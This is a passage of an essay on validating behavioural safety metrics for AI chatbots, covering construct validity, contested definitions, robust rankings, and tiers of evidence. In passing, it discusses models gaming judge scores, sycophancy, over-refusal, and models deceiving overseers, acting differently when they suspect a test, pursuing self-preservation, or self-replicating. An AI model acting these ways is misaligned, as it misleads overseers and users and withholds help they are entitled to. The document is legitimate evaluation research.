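If nobody has trained the models on anything like the test, s should be small, and differences in test scores will mostly reflect η. Training on similar dilemmas can raise s while barely changing η. Training on advice seems to have raised η, which improves both scores. Someone who sees only the test score can't tell which happened. A result of 1% is therefore good evidence about one model but poor evidence about the other, and a validation study done before the training can't show which is which.

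Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a description of intended behaviour, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which description the documents had discussed. Two such models might both pass a test made up of cases like the examples, but behave differently in other cases.

Keeping some test material secret helps to detect improvement that is limited to the published material. Huang, Zhu and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026, so developers could have trained later models on them. But the researchers withheld 229 longer conversations, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, broke the fewest rules on those too. This is good evidence that the two models didn't just memorise the public messages. It is weaker evidence that they are better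 for users, because the secret conversations came from the same collection and the same judge scored them by the same rules, and a model could follow every rule and still leave people dependent on it.

The constitution scores could have the same problem. Anthropic describes its graders as concrete enough to use directly as a training signal. If Anthropic trained a model on their grades, a higher score would show that the model had learned to get high grades. Anthropic would need other evidence, such as human readers' judgments, that the model followed the constitution more closely.

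An audit can also become a target without anyone training on it. If the chatbot team tries 20 training methods and keeps the one with the best audit result, that method will have won partly because of luck and quirks of the audit. The team would need new evidence about the winner, ideally from people who write to the chatbot about their own lives. If training on the judge's scores raises the chatbot from 4.4 to 6.1 while recipients still rate its replies at 4.2, the chatbot has learned to produce replies that the judge scores highly but recipients don't find any better.

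## What should a behavioural safety metric show before it is relied on?

Makers of AI benchmarks usually provide much less evidence than the chatbot team would need. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by a team of 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed one. Just over half (53.4%) had any evidence of construct validity, and even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

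These percentages are approximate. A single expert coded most of the papers, and a second expert recoded 46 of them, with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.52. The review also missed tests that companies publish without peer review, such as those in their system cards.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for example by checking that models don't lose marks for formatting.
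3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when test items end up in training data.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

They apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring how well models do school maths. But they think that treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning would need further evidence.

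### Standards written for safety

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* accompanies a $5 million grant programme for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Anthropic wants evaluators to define exactly what counts as a pass and to count both harmful replies and needless refusals. It also wants them to check their LLM judge against human experts, report the agreement, and avoid having a model grade itself or related models. As a rough guide, it suggests at least 100 items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single replies.

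Scores based on a limited number of test items are subject to sampling error. If two models each pass about half of 100 independent items, their scores must differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 items, about 4 points are enough. Rare failures are harder to detect. If a model fails none of n items, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, so a perfect record on 1,000 items is compatible with about three failures per 1,000 conversations.

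In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied a validity rubric to 19 existing studies. The studies covered eight properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, that could contribute to loss of control, which they define as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system. Three raters judged each study's construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the results carry over to real use) as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". They classed a study's evidence as speculative if it had one "insufficient" score, and as strong if it had two "reasonable" scores and no "insufficient" ones.

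The evidence weakly supported six of the properties and weakly counted against situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The two studies of autonomous replication gave opposing evidence. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all, and none received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. The studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so these results provide little evidence about what current models can do.

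The rubric could distinguish better between studies. Raters chose "proceed with caution" 79% of the time, so most of the evidence was bound to be rated weak. This clustering also lowers kappa, which Uuk and colleagues report as 0.24, compared with 0.67 on a statistic designed for lopsided ratings. They also estimate that stricter raters would have found situational awareness highly implausible, and more generous ones weakly plausible.

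### A gap in all three standards

Anna and Ben could each build an attunement test that follows all this advice, and the two tests could still rank the same chatbots differently. Someone who saw only Anna's results could not know that Ben's existed.

All three sets of standards call for a clear definition, but none requires evaluators to check whether their conclusion would hold under a different one. Bean and colleagues come closest, suggesting that where there is no consensus, benchmark makers should at least say what the phenomenon is not. Anna and Ben could agree, for example, that sending everyone the same sympathetic template isn't attunement. Bean and colleagues also want benchmark makers to report meaningful differences between groups of raters. This would reveal some disputes, but evaluators would still not know what to conclude from them.

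The standards also don't require evidence that a score predicts how users fare. Uuk and colleagues deliberately left out criterion evidence because properties like deception have no accepted measure to check a score against. That is a fair reason in their case, but a chatbot company can ask its users how they are faring and compare their answers with the score.

### Name the rivals before scoring

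A measure of a contested quality should come with the serious alternatives to its definition because, as Gallie argued, evidence alone may never settle what such a concept covers. Companies may also favour definitions that suit them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a working definition of artificial general intelligence suited to their own plans, and a company could likewise choose a definition of attunement that suits its chatbot. *Rigor in AI* (2025) describes "value alignment" and "hallucination" as contested too, and calls for researchers to state and justify the meaning they use.

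AI makes alternative definitions of a concept easier to find and to abuse. As *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) points out, a model can draft many plausible rubrics for one concept, each with a slightly different boundary, so choosing a rubric means choosing a construct. A team could try 20 rubrics and publish the one on which its chatbot scores best. To rule this out, the team should fix its list of rubrics before it sees any scores.

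It should also say in advance what result would count against the measure. Defenders of the grief stages could explain away a calm widow by saying she was in denial, and a team could explain away a bad result in much the same way. Desai and colleagues offer a test that a benchmark can fail. They take a benchmark that may have the wrong label, correlate its ranking of models with the rankings from other benchmarks, and calculate

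relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with the suspected concept − average |ρ| with the named concept

where |ρ| is the size of a correlation, ignoring its sign. A positive result suggests that the label is wrong. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions such as which of two people who both go to the gym is strong, where the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might name the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score was closer to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks by 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. It is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

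OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals, passed because it was much closer to other tests of needless refusal than to any capability it was compared with. But if most benchmarks for a concept such as bias are bad, a good one may fail because it doesn't resemble them. The team could use this method to check whether its attunement score actually measures sycophancy, but it would first have to decide which empathy measures are good enough to compare the score with.

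### Five models under three definitions

Once the team has several definitions, it can score every model under each and report only the comparisons that hold under all of them. Suppose Anna's rubric rewards reflecting the user's feelings, Ben's rewards meeting the user's needs, and a third colleague's rewards asking what the user wants. Five models answer 1,000 messages each, and these invented figures show the percentage of each model's replies that pass each rubric.

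| Model | Reflecting feelings | Meeting needs | Asking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 82 | 74 | 71 | 75.7 |
| K | 85 | 57 | 66 | 69.3 |
| L | 68 | 80 | 60 | 69.3 |
| M | 61 | 66 | 52 | 59.7 |
| N | 70 | 49 | 45 | 54.7 |

Let s_k(a) be model a's score under definition k, and let m be the margin that chance could explain, here about 4 points. The team reports that a is better than b only if

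s_k(a) − s_k(b) > m for every definition k

Of the ten pairs among the five models, four meet this condition: J is better than M and N, K is better than N, and L is better than M. The averages would have ranked all five models, with only K and L tied, even though K is 17 points better than L at reflecting feelings and 23 points worse at meeting needs.

More messages might settle two of the six missing comparisons. J beats K at meeting needs and asking, and K's 3-point lead at reflecting feelings could be chance. The comparison of L and N is similar. In the other four pairs (J and L, K and L, K and M, and M and N), each model is clearly better under some definition, so more messages probably won't settle them and Anna and Ben would have to argue about them.

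With only the 200 messages the team started with, the margin would be roughly 9 points, and only the comparison of J over N would remain. A large sample therefore matters more when the definition is contested, because a model must show a clear lead under several definitions.

Economists have a similar test for indices that combine several achievements. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, call a comparison robust if no set of weights within an agreed range reverses it. In the Human Development Index, some comparisons between countries were fully robust and others were fragile. The two tests are closely related. With weights w_k that add up to 1, the difference between two models' composite scores is

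w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

where d_k is the difference under definition k. If all three differences are positive, no weights can make the total negative. If one is negative, putting all the weight on it reverses the order.

Real rankings are often fragile in this way. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports. *LivingArena* (2026) has models question each other and reports the top five under different weights for asking and answering. GPT-5.5 came first under every weighting, but only six of the ten pairs among those five kept their order throughout.

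The team shouldn't fill the gaps by calling the remaining pairs equal. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) notes that approximate ties need not be transitive. With a margin of 4 points, a model that scores 70 ties with one that scores 67, which ties with one that scores 64, but the first is clearly better than the last. An incomplete ranking can still be useful. Chambers and Miller (2018) describe incomplete rankings that everyone accepts and each party can complete for itself. An employer who cares most about research and one who cares most about teaching might start from the same partial ranking of academics. Likewise, everyone on the team could agree to drop M and N, and then a bereavement charity might choose K while a service for stressed students chose L.

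This method gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the definitions. Someone who dislikes a result could add an eccentric rubric, such as one that rewards the shortest reply, and the definitions would then disagree on most comparisons. Each definition should therefore have informed supporters who can explain why it matters to users. Agreement between definitions also doesn't rule out a shared flaw. If one judge applies all three rubrics and favours longer replies, a verbose model could win under all of them.

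### Rule out the cheaper explanations

Before treating any of these scores as a measure of attunement, the team needs to show that length, sycophancy and general capability don't explain them. The padding and swapping tests cover length and fit. For sycophancy, the team needs a measure that it didn't build from the same rubric. *Pander Score* (2026) treats sycophancy as deferring to what the user believes, and its model rankings stayed the same with different judges, except among statistically tied models. If models that score higher on attunement always score higher on a measure like this too, the team should suspect that its judge is scoring agreement as understanding.

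Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as an improvement in safety, which some researchers call "safetywashing". But a correlation with capability isn't always a flaw, because a model needs some capability to work out that a joke hides distress. Subtracting everything that capability predicts would remove part of what the team wants to measure. It would be better to compare models of similar capability and check whether their attunement scores still differ in ways that users recognise.

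As HarmBench's copyright items show, the team should also test whether one number can describe the results, unless that number is only meant to add up separate goods. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting capability, robust behaviour and a company's openness separately instead of combining them into one safety score. This seems right for publication, but a company still has to make a single decision about releasing a model, so it should say how it weighed the three.

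### From the test to the people using it

A score can pass all these checks and still fail to predict what happens to users. The team should therefore follow up with a random sample of users some time after a conversation and ask whether they felt understood and whether their problem eased. The case for this standard is strong in principle. Few AI evaluations have met it so far, but the diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder shows that researchers can meet it even when a definition includes a value judgement.

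The chatbot must also behave in use as it does in the test. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) treats as a central question whether the qualities developers measure have a stable relationship to what happens after release. That relationship might not be stable if the test relies on simulated users. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes a study that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers also asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. A chatbot that does well in tests with polite, grieving users may therefore do badly with someone who swears at it.

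The same study shows why claims should be limited to the people tested. The average gap between simulated and real outcomes was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test that is fairly accurate overall could therefore mislead a company about some of its customers. Large samples don't automatically solve this. If only 50 of 1,000 messages come from one group, a pass rate near 50% for that group has a margin of error of about 14 points. Anthropic also points out that slang, crisis services and cultural norms differ between regions, so a good reply in one country may be bad in another.

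Caban suggests, as a heuristic, multiplying the validity of each stage of an evaluation to get an upper limit on the validity of the whole. If the tasks keep 70% of the valid signal, the simulated users 80% and the judge 75%, the limit is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. This is a useful reminder that problems accumulate, but in practice the three numbers would measure different things, such as the share of sound tasks and an agreement coefficient, so their product isn't a percentage of anything. I would rather see the three figures separately, since a low one shows which stage to fix first.

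Finally, the evidence goes out of date, because training can raise a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Ulurmak and Kurban see this pattern in both benchmarks and training rewards, though they don't claim that it always has the same cause. The team should repeat its checks with new messages whenever it has trained on the score, replaced the judge or released a new chatbot, and also when the best models' scores bunch together near the top. In a study that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, 29 of 60 popular benchmarks had largely lost their ability to separate leading models.

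### How much evidence for which use?

An informal search for odd behaviour doesn't need a month of follow-up interviews. The amount of validation a metric needs should grow with the damage a wrong score could do, roughly as follows.

| Standard | Exploration | Public comparison | Release decision | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the rival definitions | State your own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Say in advance what would count against the measure | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
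| Test the structure | Optional | If the score claims to reflect one quality | Same | Same |
| Rule out length, sycophancy and capability | Quick check | Yes | Yes | Yes, repeatedly |
| Check outcomes for users | No | Say if missing | Yes, where safe | Yes, where safe |
| Compare the test with real use | No | Say if missing | Yes, where safe | Yes, where safe |
| Revalidate after training | No | For each new model | For each new model | Throughout, with tests kept out of training |
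| Limit claims to the population tested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using the metric in training comes last because a wrong score there can affect every reply the chatbot gives, which is a wider effect than misleading some readers of a public comparison.

For a release decision, the team might require a model to reach a minimum score under every definition, as well as compare well with other models. If the minimum were 65%, J would pass, but K and L would not, despite their high scores under other definitions. Everyone would have to accept the minimum before seeing the results. A failure that could kill someone needs its own limit, because an average could hide it.

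Caban proposes similar tiers for agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha: at least 0.67 for exploration, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for decisions about release or compliance. The 0.67 threshold comes from Krippendorff's guidance, and the other two are Caban's. These thresholds are sensible conventions, but no experiment shows that decisions go wrong below 0.80.

Caban also argues for specifying the construct better, rather than lowering the threshold, when raters can't reach it, as with Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists. This is good advice if the raters have misunderstood the rubric. If they disagree about what a good reply is, a more detailed rubric will produce agreement only by adopting one side's definition. The team could avoid this by applying the threshold to each definition separately. People who use Anna's rubric should agree on what it implies, including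 Ben, who thinks it is the wrong rubric.

### Cost, delay and what gets left out

Small teams may not have the resources for all of these checks, but some, such as the padding and swapping tests, need few. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end chips to run 56 benchmarks on 53 models, equivalent to one chip running for six weeks. But they released the results, so a team with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare.

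AI can also help with definitions. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to turn "digital empathy" into an explicit, structured definition. An expert gave the version from a single prompt 4 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 2 for a version based on a published paper. A version from a more elaborate process, with a literature review and a simulated panel of experts, scored 1 for clarity. It scored 2 for how well it documented its sources and decisions, compared with 5 for the published work. These scores come from a single expert, who was also a co-author, so they don't establish which method is best. The study's experts each spent about 15 hours on their evaluations, so checking AI drafts can still take substantial expert time.

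Following users for a month would remain costly, but a team that can't afford it still has the option of claiming less.

A more serious worry is that these demands could delay urgent safety work. If researchers had to prove that a test of deception was valid before anyone acted on it, a dangerous model might be in use by the time they finished. Uuk and colleagues argue that when evidence of a catastrophic risk is weak, researchers should look for better evidence rather than dismiss the risk. They also point out that high external validity may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would let a model copy itself across the internet to test whether it can.

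The standards should therefore be stricter for reassurance than for warnings. One artificial experiment in which a model deceives its overseers shows that it can do so in at least some conditions. One in which it behaves well shows much less, because it might behave differently elsewhere or when it doesn't suspect a test. Whether to act on a warning also depends on the stakes. If p is the probability that the warning is right, H the harm that a precaution would prevent, and C the cost of the precaution, acting is worthwhile when

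p × H > C

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as a six-week delay, a warning with a 5% chance of being right justifies the delay. A weak measure can therefore justify pausing a release even if it is far too weak to justify approving one. Still, not every warning is worth acting on, because false alarms use up attention that other risks need, and a badly designed test may lead a chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide with the people who most need to talk.

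Strict standards might also favour qualities that are easy to measure. Annotators agree much better about whether a chatbot claims to have feelings than about whether it is empathic, so a rule requiring high agreement would approve the first measure but not the second. A similar imbalance already exists without such a rule. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, sorted by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned the tendency to make things up and 31% concerned reliable performance, while none concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. Agarwal and colleagues warn that evaluators are tempted to define concepts by what is easy to measure.

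Researchers should apply these standards to their claims but remain free to study whatever matters. Anthropic's psychologists or the chatbot team could publish interviews, disputed cases and rough scores for attunement, all labelled as exploratory, alongside well-validated scores for simpler qualities. A report should also list the important qualities it doesn't measure, so that readers don't assume the system does well on them.

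That won't remove the problem entirely. If a company has a precise score for flattery and only a folder of interviews about attunement, its engineers will probably spend most of their time reducing flattery. Lowering the standard for an attunement metric would give them a number to work on, but they might then train the chatbot to suit Judge A's taste for long replies. Until the team has a better measure of attunement, someone with the authority to delay a release should have to read the interviews.
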